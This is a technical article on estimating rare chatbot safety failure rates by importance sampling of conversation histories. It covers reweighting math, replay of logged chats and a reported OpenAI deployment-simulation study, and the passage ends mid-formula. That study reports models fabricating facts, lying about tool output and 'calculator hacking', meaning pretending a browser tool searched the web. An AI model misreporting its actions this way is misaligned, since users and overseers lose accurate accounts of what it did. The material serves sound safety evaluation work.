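# Importance sampling of conversation histories for estimating rare chatbot safety failures

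## The quantity to be estimated and the idea of reweighting

Importance sampling of conversation histories is a way to estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use when failures are rare and depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Testers run the chatbot on risky conversations far more often than these really occur, then reweight the results to match the frequencies in ordinary use. Importance sampling is an old technique. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) list the failure of an insurance company and electrical blackouts among the rare events that call for it. Its use on language models is recent, and researchers have tested parts of the method separately, on single prompts, on inputs built from templates, or on replayed traffic, where the model under test writes the next reply to a logged conversation that has been cut off after a user's turn. No published study seems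 to have oversampled whole multi-turn histories and reweighted the results to match deployment. Results on single prompts are therefore only indirect evidence about long conversations.

### The deployment failure rate

The basic unit is a single reply. Before writing it, the chatbot has a conversation history in view, written h: the earlier user and assistant turns, the user's latest message, and any stored memory or profile. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper on training models to withstand attacks spread over several turns, use nearly the same definition, without the stored memory. The deployment distribution p(h) is the share of replies in real use that follow history h. The conditional failure rate r(h) is the probability that the chatbot fails given that history, where a judge (a person or another model) decides which replies count as failures. Averaging r(h) over real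 use gives the deployment failure rate, which is the quantity to be estimated:

μ = Σ p(h) r(h)

The sum runs over all possible histories. μ is a rate per reply, so a conversation with forty user messages contributes forty histories, each containing the ones before it, and heavy users count for more than light ones. The fraction of conversations that contain a failure can be much higher than μ. Li and colleagues prove that if every turn before the first failure has a failure probability of at least p_min, a conversation of T turns contains a failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p_min)^T. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per turn, a fifty-turn conversation has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing a failure.

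Li and colleagues also point out that a history contains the model's earlier replies, so p(h) depends on the model as well as on its users. A new version of a chatbot therefore changes p(h), even if people open their conversations exactly as before.

Very small values of μ still matter. If a provider receives a million queries a day and one query in a million leads to a harmful output, it should expect one harmful output a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

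### Two sources of chance

Whether a chatbot fails depends on chance in two ways. A user arrives with a particular history, and the model, which normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, gives one of many possible replies. Angell and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations vary the inputs but take only one or a few replies to each. This can miss many failures, as their own experiment shows. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained open-weight models. For each request, they took one reply by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its top-ranked next word, and sampled 10,000 more. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, while at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judge error may account for part of the increase,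 since a judge that mislabels one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm per request. The requests were also single prompts, with no conversation before them.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always output the top-ranked token (a word or piece of a word). Only the input was random, so r(h) could only be 0 or 1, and they estimated how often an input from a specified distribution leads to a given token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting and contrasts it with estimating rare replies to a fixed prompt.

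The two sources add up in a simple way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of an evaluation score into a part from the choice of question and a part from the choice of answer. For failures labelled 0 or 1, with one reply per history, the variance of a single draw is

μ(1 − μ) = Var[r(h)] + E[r(h)(1 − r(h))]

with the histories responsible for the first term and the replies for the second. Two chatbots can share a μ of 1 in 100,000 and differ completely in this split. Suppose one of them fails every time on 1 history in 100,000 and never otherwise. All of its variance comes from the histories, and oversampling the right ones would help enormously. Suppose the other fails once in 100,000 replies whatever the history. Oversampling would then achieve nothing, because no history is riskier than any other. The method needs r(h) to differ between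 histories.

### Evidence that failures depend on the history

The clearest evidence on this comes from *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 195 everyday conversations with images. The users have legitimate goals, but an earlier fact makes a later, ordinary-looking request dangerous. For example, someone cuts raw chicken on a board and a few messages later asks about preparing tomatoes on the same board.

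Deng and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on 60 of these cases, writing each in two versions that differ in one earlier user message. In one pair, the garage clearance is 2.10 m, and the user's vehicle is 2.26 m tall in one version and 2.00 m in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. Four models answered each version three times, giving 180 trials per model and version. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted each final reply by whether it told the user to proceed as planned, intervened, asked for clarification, or did none of these clearly.

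| Model | Told the user to proceed, risk present | Told the user to proceed, risk cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Telling the user to proceed is a failure only if the risk remains, so a tester who saw only the final request could not tell which replies were failures. The figures for the version where the risk remains, 3.3% to 17.2%, are therefore estimates of the average r(h) over these 60 histories. Where the edit had removed the risk, proceeding was the right answer, and the high figures show that the models did not object to the request regardless of the history. Between 69.6% and 82.8% of the interventions changed to advice to proceed once the risk was removed.

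In the 30 pairs where the assistant's earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements, the gap between the versions was 56.7 to 65.6 percentage points, compared with 64.4 to 72.2 across all 60 pairs, so hints in the earlier replies can explain only a small part of it. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is a weaker point because it was also one of the four models under test. In a separate audit of 300 conversations from the main benchmark, its safety verdicts matched the human ones in 269. Disagreement in about one case in ten could hardly explain a gap of 65 points, but it makes a rate of 3.3% (6 of 180 trials) rather uncertain.

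These percentages measure how sensitive the models are to the history, not how often they fail in deployment. Deng and colleagues chose cases in which a risk was present, so the test does not estimate p(h), such as how often drivers of tall vehicles ask a chatbot about low garages.

### The cost of plain sampling

The direct way to include p(h) is plain sampling, which means drawing n histories from the deployment distribution, taking one reply to each, and dividing the number of failures by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), so for small μ the relative standard error is about 1/√(nμ). As Owen works out, getting that down to 10% takes about 100/μ draws, so the sample has to contain about a hundred failures. That means ten million judged replies if μ is 1 in 100,000, and a hundred billion if μ is 1 in a billion.

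Wu and Hilton note that with far fewer than 1/μ draws, the sample average is almost always zero and cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A sample with no failures still gives an upper bound on μ. The chance of n draws without a failure is (1 − μ)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives μ ≈ 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credited the formula to Hanley.

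After 10,000 clean replies, a tester can say with 95% confidence that μ is below 3 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean replies. The rule also assumes independent draws. Replies from the same conversation are not independent, so 10,000 replies from a few hundred users support a weaker bound than the rule gives.

### Drawing from one distribution and estimating for another

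Importance sampling takes the histories from a proposal distribution q(h) that favours risky ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(h) leaves μ unchanged:

μ = Σ p(h) r(h) = Σ q(h) · [p(h)/q(h)] · r(h)

The expression on the right is an average over q, with each r(h) multiplied by the importance weight w(h) = p(h)/q(h). In practice a tester draws n histories from q, has the chatbot reply once to each, labels each reply Y as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and computes

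μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(hᵢ) Yᵢ

For a given history h, Y has mean r(h), so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is μ. The tester changes only how histories are sampled. The reply still comes from the chatbot as deployed, so it needs no weight of its own.

The identity holds as long as q(h) is above zero wherever p(h) r(h) is above zero, which is called the support condition. In other words, any history that can occur in real use and produce a failure must have some chance of entering the test. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out that history's share of μ, no matter how many histories are drawn from the same proposal. Nobody knows beforehand exactly where r(h) is zero, so it is safest, as Owen says, to keep q(h) above zero wherever p(h) is.

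Suppose 1 history in 1,000 is risky, the chatbot fails on 1% of the risky ones, and it never fails on the rest. Then μ is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 plain draws, a tester expects ten risky histories and 0.1 failures. About nine times out of ten, the sample contains no failures and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least ten times μ.

Now let half of the 10,000 draws come from the risky group, with the histories inside each group keeping their natural proportions. The tester expects 5,000 risky histories and 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which recovers the rate of 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need about five million draws to reach the same relative error.

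The 500-fold saving depends on the assumption that ordinary histories, those outside the risky group, never fail. Each has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so one failure among them counts as much as 999 failures in the risky group and would raise the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 21 in 100,000. This sensitivity is appropriate, because ordinary histories are so common that even a tiny failure rate among them can dominate μ. But 5,000 draws from the ordinary group are far too few to measure such a rate.

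Estimates can also go wrong when a proposal barely meets the support condition. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare replies to fixed prompts, uses the term under-coverage for a proposal that puts too little probability on failures that matter under the original distribution. The weights on those failures become extremely large, and the estimate can become very noisy or collapse. The same problem can occur with histories. Suppose a second kind of risky history occurs 1 in 10,000 times in real use and has a failure rate of 10%, so it contributes another 1 in 100,000 to μ. If the program that writes the test conversations produces this kind only once in ten million, its weight is 1,000, and 999 out of 1,000 evaluations (at 10,000 draws each) will contain no such history. Their estimates of μ will be about half the true value, and nothing in the results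 will indicate a problem. In the rare evaluation that does catch such a failure, the estimate jumps to about 10%. The average over all evaluations is still correct, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one.

### Effective sample size

A common summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that the sample is worth. It equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single draw carries nearly everything. Owen gives an example of the bad case, in which the task is to find the probability that a software project with ten steps of random length takes more than 70 days. Stretching all ten steps fourfold made long projects common, but the 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of about 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight.

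A low effective sample size is a warning, but a moderate one is harder to interpret because the formula depends only on the weights, not on where the failures are. In the two-group example, n_e is about 5,010, half the number of draws, although the estimate of μ is 500 times more efficient than under plain sampling. Similarly, in Owen's project example, stretching only the four steps on the critical path gave an effective sample size of about 7,470 from 200,000 draws, but the variance was some 1,200 times lower than plain sampling would have given. Owen adds that the derivation treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the outcomes, although in importance sampling both depend on the same draw.

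### A rate is not a worst case

Much safety testing aims to find failures rather than to estimate how often they occur in real use. Red-teamers, who try to make a model fail, look for a history with a high r(h), and finding one is a success however seldom real users would produce it. Li and colleagues, for example, report a mean success rate of 28.98% for seven multi-turn attacks on models trained with their method. This is a failure rate given an attack, and converting it into a contribution to μ would require the frequency of such attacks in real use, which the experiment does not provide. Successful attacks also cannot simply be put into the importance sampling formula afterwards, because q(h) is seldom known for a search that keeps adjusting its prompts until the model fails.

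Importance sampling can only weight failures that it samples. Wu and Hilton argue that this makes it at least as hard as searching for failures, because the estimate will probably be zero when failing inputs are hard to find. They also argue that worst cases matter even when μ is tiny, because a change in the inputs, especially one that an adversary chooses, can make rare inputs common. A jailbreak that works half the time and appears in 1 in 10 million histories adds only 5 in 100 million to μ. If it spreads to 1 in 1,000 histories while the chatbot stays the same, it adds 5 in 10,000.

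## Obtaining the weights from logs, simulators or classifiers

Importance sampling requires only the weight p(h)/q(h), not p(h) itself, the probability that a particular conversation occurs in real use. Nobody can calculate that probability for any but the shortest conversations. A provider can draw histories from its own logs with selection probabilities that it sets. Testers without logs can generate histories with a program whose probabilities they know. If they have conversations of unknown probability, such as ones written by red-teamers, they can train a classifier to estimate the ratio from examples.

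### Weighting logged conversations

A provider's log is already a sample from p(h), so common histories fill most of it and rare ones turn up now and then. Suppose the log holds N histories. A cheap program gives each one a risk score, and the tester draws history i with a probability qᵢ that rises with the score. Drawing evenly would give every history the probability 1/N, so the weight is (1/N)/qᵢ. The tester replays n drawn histories with the model under test, labels each reply, and computes

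μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ / (N qᵢ)

Survey statisticians know this as the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, after a paper of 1943. It applies to draws with replacement, where the same history can come up twice. For draws without replacement, Horvitz and Thompson published a version in 1952 that uses πᵢ, the probability that history i enters the sample at all:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ

Each failure in the sample now stands for 1/πᵢ histories in the log. Suppose a log has ten million histories, 10,000 of them with a high score, and the tester replays 5,000 from each group. A failure among the high-scoring histories then stands for two logged histories, and a failure among the others stands for 1,998. These weights are proportional to the 0.002 and 1.998 in the two-group example, and the tester gets them without any model of how people write to chatbots.

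Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year, though on posts rather than conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each post's sampling weight w is its number of views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The constant ensures that even posts with scores near zero can be sampled, and posts that have no score yet get a typical one. The program draws the sample in a single pass over the day's posts. It computes −log(U)/w for each post, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the m posts with the smallest values. If τ is the largest value kept, the probability πᵢ that post i is sampled is approximately 1 − exp(−wᵢτ). A language model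 then labels the sampled posts. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as under sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels.

A poor risk score does not bias the estimate, because the tester still knows qᵢ. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making the score worse at distinguishing violating posts from harmless ones. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 27% wider with a moderately degraded score and 63% wider with a severely degraded one. In production, Pinterest compares estimates made with the old and new scores whenever it updates the scoring model. These updates have modestly changed the width of the confidence interval but have not shifted the estimated rate. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check this.

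A replayed history, unlike a post, can give a different result on each attempt, but this does not bias the estimate. The score can also use parts of the log that come after h, such as the old model's reply or an alarmed response from the user, as long as the tester fixes the selection probabilities before generating new replies.

### What a finite log leaves out

Weighting a sample from the log back to the log recovers the failure rate of the log, which is itself a sample of real use. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. In the first phase, users fill a pool with N histories, and in the second, the tester draws from the pool. If the histories in the pool are independent, the variance of the final estimate is

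Var(μ̂) = Var[r(h)]/N + E[Var(μ̂ | pool)]

Oversampling can shrink only the second term. The first depends on the size of the pool, and no choice of selection probabilities affects it.

This hardly matters for moderately rare histories. In the example with ten million logged histories, the number of risky ones would differ from 10,000 by about 100 from one log to another, which adds an error of about 1%. That is far smaller than the 14% error from the 5,000 risky replays in the two-group example.

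Suppose a kind of history occurs once in ten million and always leads to a failure, and so contributes 1 in 10 million to μ. A pool of one million has a 90% chance of containing no such history. The tester then cannot draw one, however strongly they favour risky histories when sampling from the pool, and the estimate omits its contribution. If the pool happens to contain one, its estimated contribution is 1 in a million, which is ten times too high. A pool of 100 million would contain about ten, with a relative error of about 32%.

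Oversampling logs lets a tester score many more histories than they replay. Running a small classifier over 100 million histories takes far less compute than generating and judging 100 million replies. The size of the pool still limits how rare a kind of history the tester can expect to find. By the rule of three, a kind of history that is absent from N independent entries could have a frequency of up to about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

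Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can use this route. Privacy rules also remove some users' conversations from the pool. Those conversations have a selection probability of zero, which violates the support condition.

### Generators with known probabilities

A tester without logs can write a program that generates histories and records the probability of each choice it makes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach to study rare errors on benchmarks that language models have nearly solved. It generates test inputs from templates whose parameters have a known distribution P, samples the parameters from a tilted distribution Q in which errors are more common, and weights the results back to P. In a still simpler case, Wu and Hilton specified the probability of every input token, so they could calculate exact ratios for tilted inputs, but those inputs were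 strings such as random hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words.

For conversations, the program could first choose a scenario z, which fixes the topic, the number of turns and whether the user mentions a crisis. A user simulator, meaning a model that writes the user's turns, then talks with the chatbot. Let s(h|z) be the probability that this exchange produces history h in scenario z. If the tester changes only how often each scenario comes up, the weight is

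p(z) s(h|z) / [q(z) s(h|z)] = p(z)/q(z)

The probability of the wording cancels out of the weight, however long the conversation is. If crisis conversations make up 0.2% of the target population and 20% of the test, each has a weight of 0.01 and any other conversation has a weight of about 1.25.

This works only if the simulated user behaves the same way in the test as in the target population. If the tester also instructs the simulated user to be more insistent, the tester has to calculate the probability of every user message under both the original and the changed instructions. An open-weight simulator provides these probabilities, but a commercial one may not. The ratios between the two probabilities also multiply over many turns.

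Anyone can use a generator, and its weights are exact, but they are exact for the simulated population. If crises really make up 0.6% of use and the generator assumes 0.2%, the estimate counts them at a third of their real frequency. Published or shared usage statistics could correct that. A difference in how people write within a scenario is harder to fix. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate these two errors for simulated customers in market research, calling them "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". Applied to a chatbot test, with r(z) as the failure rate in scenario z with real users and r_sim(z) as the rate with simulated ones, their decomposition becomes

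real rate − simulated rate = Σ [p(z) − q(z)] r(z) + Σ q(z) [r(z) − r_sim(z)]

Reweighting scenarios removes only the first sum. In Tigre and Souto's example, a company can reweight a panel that contains too many young urban shoppers. If the model also overestimates how much those shoppers want the product, reweighting does not correct that error. Likewise, if real people in a crisis hint at it but simulated people state it outright, the test measures how the chatbot responds to explicit statements rather than hints.

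### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier can supply weights when neither p(h) nor q(h) is known. The tester mixes n_p histories from deployment with n_q histories from the test and trains the classifier to output c(h), the probability that a given history came from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an ideal classifier equal n_p p(h) / [n_q q(h)], so

p(h)/q(h) = (n_q/n_p) · c(h)/(1 − c(h))

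When the samples are the same size, a history to which the classifier assigns a 2% probability of being real has a weight of about 0.02. This approach suits conversations that red-teamers wrote by hand or that came from a simulator with hidden probabilities. A provider could also run such a classifier on outside testers' conversations and return the weights without releasing its logs.

Oversampled histories have a c(h) near zero, where small errors matter most. If the classifier outputs 0.004 when the right answer is 0.002, its accuracy barely drops, but the history's weight and its contribution to μ̂ are both twice what they should be. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the general form of this the density-chasm problem. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor estimate of their ratio.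 Their toy example used two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times as wide as the other. The classifier had exactly the right mathematical form and only one parameter to fit, but with 10,000 samples its estimate was far off, and the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p/q over draws from p, exceeds about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). At 20 nats, a typical draw from p is about 485 million times as probable under p as under q. Smaller divergences can also cause errors. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an example with two round, bell-shaped clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), where a classifier's log-ratios were noticeably inaccurate even though the divergence works out to only 9 nats. When two finite samples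 separate perfectly, the fitted classifier can become more and more confident without misclassifying any point, so its odds grow without limit.

Real and simulated conversations could easily be further apart than this. If each word a user writes carried 0.1 nats of evidence about whether the user was real, 200 words would add up to 20 nats.

As a remedy, Rhodes and colleagues build intermediate datasets that lead gradually from one distribution to the other, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the estimates. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier in the chain is trained on its own pair of datasets but then applied to points from other regions. Rhodes and colleagues had already noticed this mismatch, but it caused no problems in their experiments. The method is also harder to apply to conversations,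 because intermediate examples for discrete data such as text are made by splicing parts of two real ones, and half of a deployment conversation joined to half of a test conversation would often make no sense.

Another way to narrow the gap is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier on embedded prompts, but warns that the estimated ratios can still become very uneven when the shift is large. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) fits separate density models to the embedded prompts of two programming benchmarks, then reweights a language model's results on one to predict its performance on the other.

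Reweighting by embedding gives the right answer only if histories with the same embedding fail at the same average rate in the test and in deployment. This is doubtful for conversations. The two versions of the garage conversation in Deng and colleagues' experiment differed only in the height of the vehicle, so an embedding might place them at nearly the same point.

A classifier needs a sample of deployment histories. A provider with such a sample can usually do better by drawing test histories directly from its logs, where it knows the weights exactly, and reserving the classifier for conversations from elsewhere.

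### Deployment Simulation, a test without weights

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) shows how well replayed logs perform when every history has the same weight. In this OpenAI study, the researchers used a method called Deployment Simulation. They sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replayed the history up to each turn with a newer model. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers used the share of failing replies to forecast the newer model's rate after release.

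The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. Their rates therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's use. People may well choose temporary chats for the sensitive subjects that are most important to cover in a safety test.

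The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised ones on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later found two errors in the baseline figures and corrected them when it already knew the outcomes.

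Replay predicted the direction of change in failure rates more accurately than one baseline, Challenging Prompts, which is OpenAI's existing test set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the disallowed-content categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, Replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

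The gap of 38 percentage points is less reliable than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replay was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. That test set produced no extremism failures with any model, and the scoring counted the resulting ties as misses. Without extremism, Replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

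The extremism forecasts also show how little plain sampling reveals about rare failures. Replay correctly predicted an increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, with forecast rates of 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000. With the study's small-sample adjustment, one and two failures in 200,000 replies would give these rates.

**Size of the rate.** Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Because the rates range over several orders of magnitude, even a crude forecast can achieve a high correlation. It is harder to improve on the assumption that the new model will fail exactly as often as its predecessor, and for GPT-5.4, replay did not do so overall. The table lists some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

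| Category | Replay forecast | Rate of GPT-5.2 | Actual rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Replay scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average, and a test of whether it was better gave p = 0.66. Its large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Selecting categories this way favours replay, because a forecast of no change must miss by at least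 a factor of 1.5 in those 11.

In the blind analysis, replay scored better than rates derived from Challenging Prompts in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). After the correction, it scored better in six of nine (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues no longer regard this result as confirmatory.

Replay's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Carrying over the previous rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. An audit of replayed replies would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. OpenAI knows of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the audit can be judged on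 only one positive case.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own production histories with GPT-5.4. The model and histories are the same, so apart from sampling noise, any difference between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the test environment. Comparing that run with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2 histories isolates the effect of using old histories. The two errors can partly cancel. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

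Old histories introduce error into the estimate of μ because p(h) has changed since they were collected. Better weights could in principle reduce this error, but they cannot correct for differences in the environment. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect differences between the replay and production pipelines, and they have since changed the replay pipeline. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a search result or a file may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a language model simulated the tools. When it had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood then, and records of earlier tool calls, another model could hardly distinguish its results from real ones.

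Using old histories caused only modest error between neighbouring GPT-5 models, but the error may be larger for bigger model changes. Rates also drift while a model is deployed. For the typical category, they varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones, although system prompt changes may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better source of histories than the long windows they used.

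### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

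An average factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but the factor varies widely between categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models and found errors about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents and tool use as in the others. About 67% of their sample had two user turns or fewer. WildChat therefore offers few examples for studying failures that build up over a long conversation, and oversampling its longer conversations could not add kinds of history that it lacks.

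A provider could perhaps help by training a classifier to distinguish WildChat conversations from its own traffic, then publishing a weight for each WildChat conversation. Outsiders cannot do this because they have no sample of current traffic. WildChat may also differ too much from that traffic for the weights to be accurate.

### The detection floor and the proposal for rarer failures

OpenAI's page states that Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Three of the four deployments supplied about 200,000 conversations each, so at that rate a tester would expect one failure on average and would see none 37% of the time. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 20 million replies. The paper by Williams and colleagues gives a higher threshold, 0.00286% or about 1 in 35,000, for reliably detecting an unknown kind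 of misbehaviour in an audit of 700,000 replies, assuming that detection requires at least ten examples.

Both limits leave out rare failures, which would matter most if they were catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations and would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They propose that future versions oversample histories that make misalignment more likely and then correct for this, which is importance sampling of logged histories. OpenAI has not reported results from this.

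The four works they cite for this proposal supply parts of it. Wu and Hilton tilt the input, but they use models of one to four layers and write the input distributions themselves. With 65,536 model calls per estimate, their importance sampling methods beat plain sampling on outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and tilt the reply, as does *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which appeared after the proposal, in September 2026. The other two cited works, both from 2025, are *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* by Chowdhury and colleagues and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones and colleagues.

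Pinterest's system is a closer model for obtaining the weights than any of these language-model experiments. If OpenAI followed it, it would score its logged histories, draw them with known probabilities, replay them and divide each result by the probability of drawing that history. To estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, it would need a pool of perhaps 100 million and a score that ranks the few relevant ones highly. Williams and colleagues add that even a skewed sample would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that conversations with older models don't bring out.

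## Which histories to oversample, and by how much

Any proposal that meets the support condition gives an unbiased estimate of μ, but proposals differ in the variance of the estimate, and so in how many tests they need for a given accuracy. The best proposal is proportional to p(h)√r(h). It leaves far more of the tests on ordinary histories than drawing each history in proportion to the failures it causes in real use, p(h)r(h). If a chatbot's failures are partly random, sampling in proportion to p(h)r(h) may be no better than plain sampling.

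### The variance of the weighted estimate

One draw adds w(h)Y to the sum. Since Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the average of (wY)² for a given history is w(h)²r(h). Averaging this over the proposal gives

Σ q(h) [p(h)/q(h)]² r(h) = Σ p(h)² r(h)/q(h)

The variance of a single draw is this average minus μ², and taking n independent draws divides it by n:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [Σ p(h)² r(h)/q(h) − μ²]

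When the test samples histories as often as they occur in real use (q = p), the variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/n, the same as for plain sampling. A history adds most to the variance if it is common in real use, sometimes leads to a failure, and is rarely sampled in the test.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows which q makes the sum smallest. For any two lists of numbers, the square of the sum of their products is at most the product of their sums of squares. Applied to the lists p√r/√q and √q, it gives

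(Σ p√r)² ≤ (Σ p²r/q)(Σ q) = Σ p²r/q

because q sums to 1. The two sides are equal only if the lists are proportional to each other, which means that q(h) is proportional to p(h)√r(h). The variance is then [(E[√r])² − μ²]/n, where E is the average over deployment. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, prove this for any simulation whose outcome is random even when its input is fixed, and apply it to the reliability of wind turbines.

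Under this rule, a history with 100 times the failure rate of another should be oversampled 10 times as strongly, not 100 times.

### Why p(h)r(h) is usually the wrong target

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, credits the better-known rule, q proportional to p(h)r(h), to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall. This rule is correct when the input determines the outcome. If every history either always fails or never fails, r is 0 or 1, so r equals √r and the two rules agree. Every draw is then a failure with weight μ, so the variance is zero. Angell and colleagues use the better-known rule correctly because they draw replies to a fixed request and their judge is a fixed yes/no function of the reply.

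*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives the same formula for failures that are random given the input, where it no longer holds. Putting q = pr/μ into the variance gives

Var(μ̂) = μ(A − μ)/n

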